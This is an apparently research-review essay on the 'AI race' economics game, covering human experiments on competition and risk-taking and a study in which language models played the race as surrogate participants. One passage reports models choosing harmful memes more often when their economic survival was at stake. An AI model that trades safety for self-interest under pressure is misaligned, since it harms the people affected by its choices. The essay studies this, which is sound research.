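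The 60% ceiling would be a good place to start, because opening with Unsafe and staying Safe earn almost the same there against a rival who copies. The main measure should be the share of Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 4, which every race includes. In those rounds, players who don't know the length should choose Unsafe less often than players who do if the threat of retaliation matters most, and more often if securing an early lead matters more to them. Comparing the last round of each race would show whether knowing when it ends leads to a final rush of Unsafe choices. The experimenters should also let people play several races against new rivals, since Dal Bó and Fréchette's results suggest that the effect could be small in a first race and much larger by the seventh.

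## Does competition itself cause the risk-taking?

The AI race experiment can't show whether competition makes people choose Unsafe, because every participant had a rival and could win the same prize of 100 ECU. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation but still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation "rather than only individual risk". Evidence for that advice has to come from other experiments, in which researchers varied the competition.

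Three claims are easy to confuse. Competition may lead people to take more risks than they would alone. Among competitors, those who are behind may take more risks than those who are ahead. And competition may make people care less about harm to others. Any of these can be true without the other two. For example, if people who are behind take more risks than they would alone and people who are ahead take fewer, competition may not change the average level of risk-taking.

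### The missing control conditions

The most obvious missing condition is a player without a rival. Suppose a participant runs the only company in the market, receives 50 ECU at the end (the average share of the prize in a pair), and earns 1 ECU for each Safe round and 2 for each Unsafe one. This player would earn as much on average as each member of a pair in which both made the same choices as the solo player. Always choosing Unsafe would therefore earn slightly more than always choosing Safe at the 10% risk ceiling, but much less at 60% and 90%, where no mixture of the two earns more than always choosing Safe. If solo players still chose Unsafe at those higher ceilings, the reason would have to be something like boredom, curiosity, enjoyment of risk or a misunderstanding of the rules.

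At the 60% ceiling, participants with a rival chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The race would account for about 46 percentage points of that if solo players chose Unsafe 10% of the time, but only about 6 if they did so 50% of the time, and the existing data are compatible with both.

A rival changes several things at once, and a third condition could help to separate them. Experimenters could match some participants with a computer and tell them that it always chooses Safe. This adds a prize for finishing ahead, but no uncertainty about the rival and no retaliation:

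| Opponent | What the condition adds | Most profitable number of Unsafe choices in nine rounds, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 |
| Computer known to choose Safe | A prize for finishing ahead | 1 |
| Another participant | Uncertainty and possible retaliation | Depends on the rival |

People may feel less rivalry towards a computer than towards a person, so the middle condition might understate the appeal of winning.

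The experimenters could also keep the human rival and make winning less valuable, but simply reducing the prize would not work well in this game. The prize is most of what a player loses in a setback, so with a smaller prize, players lose less by being reckless. In a nine-round race at the 60% ceiling against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who has already chosen Unsafe once loses about 6 ECU on average by choosing it a second time if the prize is 100 ECU, but less than 0.2 ECU if the prize is 10 ECU. Participants might therefore choose Unsafe more often in the less competitive race. The experimenters could avoid most of this problem by keeping the total prize at 100 ECU and dividing it more evenly, with perhaps 60 for the winner and 40 for the loser. They would also have to expose losers to setbacks in both versions, since otherwise finishing second would be a safe way to collect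 40 ECU.

A solo condition wouldn't need an unusually large sample. The published effect sizes imply that participants' shares of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the experimenters would need about 90 solo players and 45 to 90 pairs, depending on how alike the two players in a pair behave.

### People also take risks without a rival

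*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) included a solo condition in a different game. The 240 participants, recruited at Maastricht University, watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second. It was more likely to fall than rise. Participants could stop it at any time within 90 seconds, and it stopped automatically if it reached zero.

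In the contest, the player in each pair who stopped at the higher number won €1.50. In the solo version, participants played for the same prize, and their chance of winning was the number they stopped at divided by 30. Stopping immediately, at 15, therefore gave a 50% chance of winning, the same as in the contest if both players stopped immediately.

Solo players had no reason to wait, since the number fell on average and took their chance of winning down with it. In the contest, however, two players who both stop immediately are not in equilibrium. A player who waits for a small rise, at the risk of a large fall, can beat a rival who stopped at 15 more than half the time. If people cared only about winning, they would therefore have taken risks in the contest and none in the solo version. In the last five of ten periods of each version, this is how often they let the number run:

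| Chance that the number rises at each step | Contest | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| 33.8% | 26.2% | 36.2% |

None of the three differences between the versions is statistically significant. In the middle row, where theory predicts the greatest losses from risk-taking in the contest, the *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 8 points, so a moderate effect of competition remains possible. But even when they had no opponent, most people in that condition took a risk that lowered their chance of winning.

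Everyone played both versions, and the order also mattered. In the middle condition, participants who started with the contest let the number run 12.5 percentage points more often in the contest than alone (*p* = 0.001). Those who started alone did so 7 points less often in the contest, which could be chance. In the condition with the steepest fall, participants who started alone were 25.5 points less likely to take the risk in the contest. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people enjoy gambling for its own sake and that a contest can displace this motive as well as add a new one. They proposed this after seeing the data, and they note that an urge to do something rather than nothing would produce the same results.

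Such an urge could also affect the AI race game, where choosing Safe nine times in a row is rather dull. Unlike players of that game, participants in Maastricht learned nothing about their rival until a period was over, so they couldn't respond to the rival's choices during it. Their contest tested the effect of a prize for outperforming someone else, but not the effect of watching a competitor pull ahead.

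### Strengthening the competition

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, compared individual pay with a tournament in which players could follow their rivals. They gave 280 Norwegian students 100 units of experimental money in each of nine rounds. Students could invest any part of it in a gamble with a two-thirds chance of losing the investment and a one-third chance of earning 2.5 times the amount, for an average profit of 17%.

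Some students kept what they earned. Others competed in groups of three, where the one with the most money after nine rounds received 600 Norwegian kroner (about $108) and the other two got nothing beyond a small fee for taking part. Half of each set made a new decision and saw the results after every round, while the other half did so only after every third round. The average investments were:

| | Individual pay | Tournament |
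|---|---|---|
| Decisions and results every round | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| Decisions and results every three rounds | 59.1 | 54.7 |

Students in the tournament invested more than those outside it only when they decided and received results every round. Eriksen and Kvaløy's test of this 11-unit difference gives a very small *p*-value, but it treats each student's nine decisions as if nine different people had made them. In round 1, with one decision per student, the two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.20). A regression that allows for repeated decisions supports the more general finding that the tournament's effect depends on how often people decide and see results. In the journal version, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) describe the pattern more cautiously, as a tendency towards more risk-taking in tournaments with more frequent evaluation.

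*The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) varied the strength of competition among participants who all had at least one rival. In each of 20 rounds, 178 participants decided how many of 100 boxes to open. One box contained a red chip, which destroyed everything the player had collected and cost a small penalty. The others contained green chips, which were useful only for winning a prize.

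Participants competed in groups of two or eight. In half of the groups, the player with the most green chips won. In the rest, a player's chance of winning was proportional to the number of chips, so a player with slightly fewer chips than a rival still had nearly the same chance. These were the average numbers of boxes, with the theoretical predictions in brackets:

| | Two players | Eight players |
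|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning proportional to chips | 36 (25) | 35 (38) |
| Most chips wins | 38 (45) | 51 (61) |

Participants took clearly more risks only when they had seven rivals and the top player was certain to win, although in theory either change alone should have increased risk-taking. This result is fairly strong because the researchers compared whole groups rather than treating each decision as independent, and the differences between this condition and the neighbouring ones were still significant (*p* = 0.006 and 0.004).

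The AI race game has two players, and the one who is ahead wins the prize. The closest condition in the box game is the one with an average of 38 boxes, where players took hardly more risk than in the gentler two-player contest. If the same pattern holds in races, the AI race experiment used a form of competition that adds little risk-taking, and a race among many companies could add more. However, participants in the box game weren't told what other players chose, so the comparison leaves out the reactions to a rival that Fernández Domingos and Han consider most important.

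In a later experiment, *No guts, no glory* (2015), Eriksen and Kvaløy varied both the number of rivals and the information participants had about them. The best strategy in every version was to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10% of participants followed this strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took even more risk as the game went on. Participants took significantly less risk when the tournament had fewer contestants, and also when the researchers stopped showing them what the winners of each round had chosen. Because taking no risk was always best, the extra risk in the more competitive versions was a mistake rather than a sensible response to the incentives.

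Together, these experiments provide reasonable evidence that stronger competition can increase risk-taking, especially when there are many rivals, a single winner and frequent news about how others are doing. They provide much less evidence that people are more reckless with one rival than with none, a comparison the AI race experiment does not include.

### Do people take more risks when they are behind?

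In the AI race game, whether a player is behind depends on the players' earlier choices. Contest experiments can avoid this by giving one player a head start. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had pairs of participants choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and varied the size of one player's lead. Most participants behaved much as the theory predicted. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, players who were behind tended to take higher risks.

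In Nieken and Sliwka's theory, a leader's best choice depends on whether the two players' gambles succeed or fail together. If the risks are independent, gambling usually gives the leader another way to lose the lead. If the same event decides both gambles, the leader can copy the rival and stay ahead whatever happens. Progress in the AI race game is like the second case, since Unsafe always gains half a step more than Safe. A leader who matches the rival's choice always keeps the lead, although every Unsafe choice still raises the risk of a setback. So the usual expectation that leaders play safe and followers gamble only partly applies to this game.

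The students in Eriksen and Kvaløy's tournament did follow the usual pattern. When they received results every round, those in the lead invested an average of 47 units and those behind invested 68. The gap remained large after the researchers controlled for sex and previous investment. When they received results every three rounds, leaders also invested less than those behind in the last three rounds (55 compared with 77). Leaders invested more in the middle three rounds (62 compared with 45), but that difference could be due to chance.

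Luck played a large part in who was ahead in this tournament, which makes the comparison more convincing than the one in the AI race game. But students who were behind had often just lost money, and people may take more risks after a loss even when they have nobody to catch. Spadoni and Potters found a similar pattern in the box game, where participants opened about two more boxes in the round after they drew a red chip, even though every round was a new contest and nobody started behind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare students who lost the same gambles with and without rivals.

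Outside the laboratory, *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studied 130 professional biathlon races. Biathletes alternate between skiing and shooting at targets, and they lose time for every miss. An athlete who skis fast just before shooting saves time but arrives out of breath, so the researchers treated fast skiing before the last round of shooting as risk-taking. Athletes who skied one standard deviation faster missed about 6% more shots, which confirmed that skiing fast was risky.

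Athletes skied about 0.2 standard deviations faster when one competitor was less than five seconds ahead than when nobody was that close. A competitor less than five seconds behind made only about a quarter as much difference, so the chance to catch someone apparently motivated athletes more than the fear of being caught. The added danger was very small. Based on figures from the men's mass-start race at the 2017 world championships, the effect was roughly half a second saved and one extra miss per 130 starts.

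Gürtler and colleagues didn't control who was near whom, so other explanations are possible. A skier just behind another has less wind resistance and someone to set the pace. The researchers argue against these explanations because the effect was larger in the fourth lap than in the third, whereas shelter from the wind should help equally in both. They also surveyed athletes about their willingness to take risks and found that the effect remained after controlling for the answers.

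The biathletes responded more strongly the closer a competitor was. The researchers' theoretical model also predicts that people who are behind take fewer risks as the gap grows, because the effort is less likely to change the result. Eriksen and Kvaløy's students, by contrast, invested more the further behind they were. This makes sense because one lucky gamble in their tournament could make up for a large deficit, and second place was worth no more than third. But a skier can gain only a few seconds on one section of the course.

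Catching up in the AI race game is also slow, because a player gains at most half a step per round. This suggests that the effect is strongest for players who are just behind. But a setback does no harm to players who expect to lose anyway, so those who are far behind also have a reason to choose Unsafe. In Fernández Domingos and Han's main regression, every additional step is assumed to have the same effect on the odds of choosing Unsafe, so the regression would not detect such a pattern.

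### Leaders and followers in patent races

Patent-race experiments resemble technology competition more closely than gambles or biathlon do. Players pay to advance through several stages of research, and whoever finishes first wins the patent. They choose how much to spend but not how much danger to accept, so the experiments can show whether people speed up when they are behind, but not whether they would give up safety to do it.

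*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory of such races by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers. The theory predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower, and that the follower will invest less and less as the gap widens, until the leader effectively has a monopoly. In the experiment, leaders didn't invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind, and the races didn't turn into monopolies. Tied players did invest more near the finish, as the theory predicts, but players in general invested more as they advanced, so this may have had little to do with being tied.

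A newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, assigned some players to start ahead and others behind. On average, players made the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when behind. Those who started behind were also less likely to win. These results are closer to the theory than Zizzo's, and they don't support the idea that people who fall behind usually try hardest to catch up.

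In a patent race, a follower who spends heavily and loses has wasted the money, so giving up can be sensible, whereas a follower in the AI race game wastes nothing by choosing Unsafe, even if it loses. A company that fell behind could be in either situation. Catching up might require expensive computers and staff, which would discourage it from trying, or it might only require skipping tests, which would save money and time. Whether being behind leads to recklessness may depend on which is the quicker way to catch up.

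### Harm to people outside the contest

None of the contest and patent-race experiments tested whether competition weakens concern for others. When participants took a risk, they could lose their own investment, chips or chance of a prize, but no bystander lost anything. Embrey and colleagues' game represents fund managers who gamble with clients' money. They considered adding a passive participant who would bear the losses, but decided against it so that generosity and guilt wouldn't obscure the effect of the incentives.

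The AI race game doesn't test this claim either. An Unsafe choice can cost the rival money, but that is part of competing, and a setback harms only the player who suffers it. People may choose Unsafe because they are greedy, bored or competitive, but their choice doesn't show that they would endanger the public.

Experimenters could test whether competition weakens concern for others by making a setback also cancel a donation to charity, both for people who play alone and for people with a rival. The donation should make both groups more careful. If it has much less effect on people with a rival, competition has probably weakened their concern for others. Comparing only how often each group chooses Unsafe would not be enough, because people with a rival also have a selfish reason to choose it.

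### Would less competitive pressure help?

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency, coordination, monitoring and credible commitments to safety could reduce the pressure on developers to match each other's unsafe behaviour. They propose future experiments on most of these, as well as on liability and on protection for competitors who have fallen behind. The contest experiments support some of this advice better than the rest.

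The evidence is strongest for easing competition in a crowded race with a single winner. In the box game, reducing the number of players from eight to two lowered the average from 51 boxes to 38, and giving players with fewer chips a fair chance lowered it to 35. Making both changes did not lower it further. By analogy, a policy that let several developers profit from a new technology might reduce risk-taking even if the number of developers stayed the same. But the experiment gives little reason to expect that easing competition between two companies already well ahead of everyone else would help much. Embrey and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since people who no longer had a rival kept taking about as much risk as before.

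Transparency may increase risk-taking. In Eriksen and Kvaløy's first tournament, participants took more risk when they frequently received information about rivals, and in their second, withholding information about winners' choices reduced risk-taking. Embrey and colleagues mention another experiment in which financial professionals took more risk when they were ranked against each other, even without a prize for the top rank, though students did not. Gürtler and colleagues advise managers who want careful employees not to tell them how they are doing compared with their colleagues, which is nearly the opposite of what Fernández Domingos and Han recommend.

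The two recommendations are compatible if they concern different kinds of information. News that a competitor is about to release a better model may push a developer to hurry, while proof that the competitor is completing its safety tests may ease that pressure. The AI race game can't separate these effects because its players saw both the rival's choices and the rival's progress after every round. Players who saw their rival choose Safe learned that they could be careful too, but those who saw their rival choose Unsafe learned that they were falling behind, and they tended to choose Unsafe themselves. Transparency might therefore reduce risk-taking among developers who are mostly careful and increase it among those who aren't. An experiment could test this by showing some pairs only each other's precautions, some only each other's progress, and some nothing until the end.

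Nieken and Sliwka's experiment and Eriksen and Kvaløy's tournament give some support for protecting competitors who have fallen behind. But the biathletes took the most risk when a competitor was just ahead, and players in the newer patent-race experiment tried hardest when they were tied. If developers behave like them, helping those behind catch up could make the race closer and more dangerous. A reward for finishing second would avoid this, because it leaves the loser better off without bringing the competitors closer together.

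The phrase "rather than only individual risk" is the least supported part of the advice, if it means that easing competition would improve safety more than making developers bear more of the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk, and the higher rate of Unsafe play at the 10% ceiling may mean that what players personally stood to lose from a setback affected their choices. They did not estimate the corresponding effect of competition. To find out which kind of policy works better, they would have to vary both in the same experiment, for instance by having some people play alone and others in pairs at each risk ceiling.

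## Do AI models behave like people in the same game?

AI models that play the AI race game differ widely from one another, and no model tested so far plays in as many different ways as people do. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues posted a study in which language models took the place of human participants. In each round, the researchers gave the model a description of the race and had it choose for its company. The main comparison with people covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, ten at each risk ceiling, which produced 60 records per model to compare with the records of 340 people. All the findings are exploratory.

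### Does the model understand the game?

A model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. If it chooses Safe only because the word sounds responsible, its choice reveals nothing about how it weighs speed against risk. Pham and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test understanding before they interpret behaviour. They put 41 questions about the race, in several versions, to a model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and collected 685 answers:

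| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payment for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state of the race from its history | 37.0% |
| Updating the state of the race | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could state the rules, but it usually got the state of the race wrong when it had to apply them. Its accuracy over all questions rose from 52.1% to 75.6% when the prompt included the result of the necessary calculation.

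These failures are weak evidence about leading models, because this version of Qwen is old and small. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists it as a September 2024 release with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers also asked for answers on a single line, which may have left the model no room to write out its working. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the same model scored 75.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, so it could handle harder mathematics under other conditions.

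A more serious problem is that the test of understanding covered only Qwen, which isn't one of the seven models compared with people. The study therefore doesn't show whether those seven could follow the race.

Qwen's choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. It chose Unsafe 52.0% of the time with the standard prompt and 60.8% with an added card showing what each choice would bring in the current round, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers also told the race as eight stories, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different choices than an abstract version of the game, by up to 34 percentage points, when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. In the story about a technology race, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any ceiling. Since it also failed the comprehension questions for these versions,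 the results show that it was sensitive to wording but don't show that it had a strategy.

### How often did the models choose Unsafe?

The seven models differed too much for an average to describe them. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

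The models also responded differently to the risk ceiling. For five of them, Pham and colleagues report the share of Unsafe choices at each ceiling over the whole race. The human figures leave out the first round:

| | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
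| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

From the lowest ceiling to the highest, Unsafe play fell by 21 to 46 points among the Gemini models and by about 8 points among people. GPT-5-nano played cautiously at every ceiling. Each figure for the models is based on only ten races, so small differences between them mean little.

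Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to the ceiling, choosing Unsafe in nearly every round at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate was 33%, so it probably mostly chose Safe at 60% too. If so, it followed the plan that earns two players the most when both follow it, which is to choose Unsafe at 10% and Safe at 60% and 90%. The evolutionary model predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at 60%, because a player can profit from a rival's caution. A copy of Claude Opus 5 is unlikely to do that, so the plan works well in these races but might do badly against people.

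### Are people more varied than models?

Pham and colleagues compared how varied the play was using a program that groups similar records without being told what to look for. It found eleven groups in the choices and positions of the first five rounds. People's records appeared in all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's records that fitted a group fell into two, as did 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

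The researchers also trained a simple prediction method to identify a player, from five rounds of play, as either a person or a specific one of the seven models. Guessing among these eight options would be right 12.5% of the time. The method recognised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time but people only 33% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight. People were hard to recognise because some played like one model and some like another.

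GPT-5.4-nano is a partial exception. Its average was close to the human average, and its play was far from uniform, since 52% of its records fitted none of the eleven groups. However, its play varied in a different way from people's.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human records come from 340 people, whereas each model's records come from one system playing repeatedly. One person who played 60 races might be just as consistent as a model. A larger sample is also more likely to include rare patterns. The result still matters for anyone who wants to replace participants with models, because running one model 340 times is not equivalent to recruiting 340 people. Mixing several models would widen the range of behaviour, but it would not necessarily match the human range.

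### Do models respond to rivals and race position?

Pham and colleagues also trained a random forest, the prediction method they had used on the human data, on each model's choices. The table compares how much the different clues contributed to its predictions, and shows no common pattern among the models:

| | Most important clue | Its share | Share of the rival's previous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
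| People | Rival's previous choice | 48% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rival's previous choice | 51% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rival's previous choice | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Rival's previous choice | 34% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Risk ceiling | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Risk ceiling | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano | Race position | 44% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Race position | 33% | 7% |

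GPT-5.4-nano, the model closest to the human average, thus resembled people very little in this respect. Its choices were also hard to predict. Given one Unsafe and one Safe choice, the method rated the Unsafe one as more likely to be Unsafe only 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Pham and colleagues attribute the figure for Claude Opus 5 to the ceiling, not to a strong response to the rival. Both players in each race were copies of Opus and faced the same ceiling, so both chose Unsafe when the ceiling was low and Safe when it was high. The rival's previous choice therefore predicts the player's next choice even if neither responds to the other. This may also at least partly explain why Claude Sonnet 5 appears to behave like people.

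### What happens when the prompt assigns a personality?

Pham and colleagues also told models what kind of executive was running the company, using six descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. The descriptions were based on the six gambles that human participants chose from. Seven models played with all six, including two that were not in the main comparison. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play least for GPT-5-nano (50.5 points) and most for GPT-5.6 Terra (98.3 points). The rise was 61.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.6 for Claude Opus 5.

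People's choice of gamble had almost no connection with how often they chose Unsafe. But a gamble choice and an assigned personality aren't equivalent. The gamble roughly measures a disposition the person already has, while the personality is an instruction that stays in the prompt throughout the race, which is closer to telling a participant how to play.

Models also follow such instructions to different degrees. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences assigned to models with those inferred from their choices in games. The two broadly matched, but how closely depended on the model and the preference.

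These effects are so large that using personalities to bring models closer to people is risky. A researcher could produce almost any average rate of Unsafe play, including the human one, by mixing cautious and bold descriptions. Matching the human rate this way would show only that the researcher had found the right mixture for that experiment.

### Races with three to five players

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played 180 races among three, four or five copies of themselves. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%.

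GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe less often in two-player races (about 55% of the time) than in three-player races, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of having more rivals. Adding players also changed the payments for each round and the length of the prompt, and the researchers ran no two-player races designed to match the larger ones.

Pham and colleagues then looked at whether companies behaved differently when they were ahead or behind. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for GPT-5-nano after the first round:

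| Personality in the prompt | Leading or tied for the lead | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Bold | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

When companies had no personality, those in last place chose Unsafe more often than leaders did, as one would expect if falling behind leads to risk-taking. Leaders chose Unsafe more often than those in last place when companies had a moderate or bold personality.

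Unsafe companies tend to end up in the lead, so the researchers don't conclude that being ahead makes a bold company more reckless. If some companies chose Unsafe in 80% of rounds and others in 40%, whatever their position, then after a few rounds most of the leaders would come from the first group and most of the stragglers from the second. Leaders would then choose Unsafe much more often than stragglers, even though no company had responded to its position.

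The pattern without a personality might also simply result from how the researchers count leaders. They include companies tied for the lead, so when all companies have chosen Safe from the start, they are all leaders. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe, so many of its leaders were probably in such races. That would lower the rate at which leaders chose Unsafe even if position had no effect.

Position hardly affected GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Leading companies chose Unsafe 3.3% of the time with a cautious personality and 99.3% of the time with a bold one, and trailing companies chose it at almost the same rates.

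### Later tests with other models

Most of the models in the race study are small, inexpensive versions, and none are among the strongest models of late 2026. No one appears to have repeated the race game with those stronger models. The nearest later study is *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), by Huynh, Pham and colleagues, who are largely the same group. They had five models play the savings game that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used to study uncertain endings. In that game, a group that collects too little risks losing everything its members have kept.

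The researchers varied the risk from zero to certainty. Four of the five models contributed about a fair share of 20 units at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though there was nothing to protect. In separate questions, three of the models mostly knew which of two plans paid better at each level of risk, but they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. Qwen's failure to understand the race shows why researchers need to test understanding before interpreting a model's choices as strategy, but these results show that passing such a test isn't sufficient.

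Stating the goal more clearly changed some of this behaviour. With neutral wording and no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18.0 units on average. When the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3. With the same goal and a 10% risk, it contributed 19.8, even though contributing nothing gives the highest average payoff. Strong risk aversion could explain that contribution, but not the contributions at zero risk without the stated goal.

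Huynh and colleagues also solved the problem of copies by pairing models with partners that followed fixed rules. For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions when the partners always gave the same amount, and the level of risk had little effect. These models responded to their partners but rarely found the most profitable reply.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took part in both studies. It contributed exactly its fair share almost every time in the savings game, but it chose Unsafe in most rounds of the race, even at the 90% ceiling. Its behaviour in one game was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

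### What can AI players add to human experiments?

Models make it easy to try many versions of a game. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which models repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Conflict broke out in 65% of two-player games with no known end. It rose to 81.3% with three players and to 100% when two players knew the game would last ten rounds, and fell to 42.5% when two players could exchange messages. The race experiment with people included none of these variations. Running games with models could help researchers choose which variations to test on people, but the results need careful reading. In Chupilkin's game, for example, a single attack counts as conflict, so adding a third player makes conflict more likely even if no player becomes more aggressive.

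Trial runs with AI models can also reveal flaws in an experiment before anyone pays participants. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses models this way to improve later studies with people. A trial of the race game might have exposed the unclear instruction about which earnings a setback destroys.

Replacing people with models is much harder to justify. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave eight models, all now outdated, a simple game about requesting money. The models' answers differed from people's and changed with the language of the prompt. Newer work is more encouraging but still mixed. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects in a survey experiment, but not reliably their size.

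Models are especially unreliable stand-ins for people when a treatment has no effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models with human results from 156 earlier studies. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. In the AI race experiment, the preregistered comparison found no significant effect of raising the ceiling from 60% to 90% in people, but the same change reduced Unsafe play by 18 points in Gemini 3 Flash.

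Hullman and colleagues accept using AI models to explore ideas but argue that a test meant to confirm a hypothesis needs human data. Researchers can combine a small human sample with many model responses and use the human answers to correct the models' errors. This can make estimates more precise without introducing bias if the method's assumptions hold, but the gain is small if the models predict people poorly.

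Records of how people played could also make the models better stand-ins for people. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, turned such records into short descriptions of players and gave them to models. With these descriptions, models better predicted the results of new versions of the same kind of game. Descriptions from one kind of game helped less reliably with another and sometimes made predictions worse. For the AI race, researchers could build descriptions from records of Fernández Domingos and Han's participants, use them to predict play at a new ceiling, such as 30%, and then check the prediction with people.

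Human data matter less for understanding how AI models behave under pressure. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as investors choosing which internet memes to back, including some harmful ones. On average, the models chose harmful memes 15 percentage points more often when their economic survival was at stake. Unlike the race study, this experiment varied the pressure itself, but the pressure came from the threat of economic failure rather than the presence of a rival.

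## What happens in richer games, with more players and shared danger?

The AI race game leaves out much of what worries people about real races. It has only two players, and a setback harms only the player who took the risk. The players can't talk or sign agreements, and they can punish each other only by choosing Unsafe themselves. Researchers have studied most of these missing features in other games, many about climate change, but no published experiment with human players appears to have added any of them to the AI race game.

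### When one player's risk endangers both

Sharing the danger may sound like a reason for people to be more careful, but it could make Unsafe more tempting. Suppose a setback wiped out both players' earnings, and its probability depended on the share of Unsafe choices among all the choices the two had made. A player who always chose Unsafe against an Always Safe rival would then face only half the risk, because the rival's Safe choices would count too. In a nine-round race, the expected earnings in ECU would be:

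| | Private risk, 60% ceiling | Shared risk, 60% ceiling | Private risk, 90% ceiling | Shared risk, 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two Always Safe players | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 48.6 | 85.1 | 12.2 | 66.9 |
| Always Safe against Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Each of two Always Unsafe players | 27.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

With private risk, Always Unsafe earns less than Always Safe against a Safe rival at both ceilings. With shared risk, it earns more against both Safe and Unsafe rivals, yet two Unsafe players earn far less than two Safe ones. Shared risk therefore makes the race a prisoner's dilemma for players choosing between these two strategies. With more players, each one's Unsafe choices would be a smaller part of the total, and the temptation to choose Unsafe would grow. Some people might avoid Unsafe choices out of concern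 for the others.

The best-known experiment on shared danger is *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), by Milinski and colleagues. It introduced the savings game that Fernández Domingos and colleagues later used to study uncertain endings. Here, six students with €40 each had ten rounds to collect €120 or risk losing whatever they had kept. Milinski and colleagues set this risk at 90%, 50% or 10%, with ten groups at each level:

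| Risk if the group misses the target | Average amount kept if nobody contributes | Amount kept if everyone gives a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% were reasonable, since students kept more on average by not contributing. At 50%, contributing and not contributing were equally good. The failures at 90% are more striking because half of the groups missed the target even though reaching it would have left them five times as much money.

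These students seem to have paid more attention to the level of risk than players in the AI race game, who chose Unsafe about equally often at the 60% and 90% ceilings. But the contrast is uncertain because there were only ten groups at each level. The difference between one success and five could be chance (*p* is about 0.14 for the counts alone), though the difference between none and five is harder to attribute to chance (*p* is about 0.03).

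The savings game also has a target that, once reached, removes the danger completely. A student whose group is €4 short in the last round can rescue everyone, including themselves, by giving €4. The shared version of the race has no such target, and each Safe choice only makes a setback slightly less likely.

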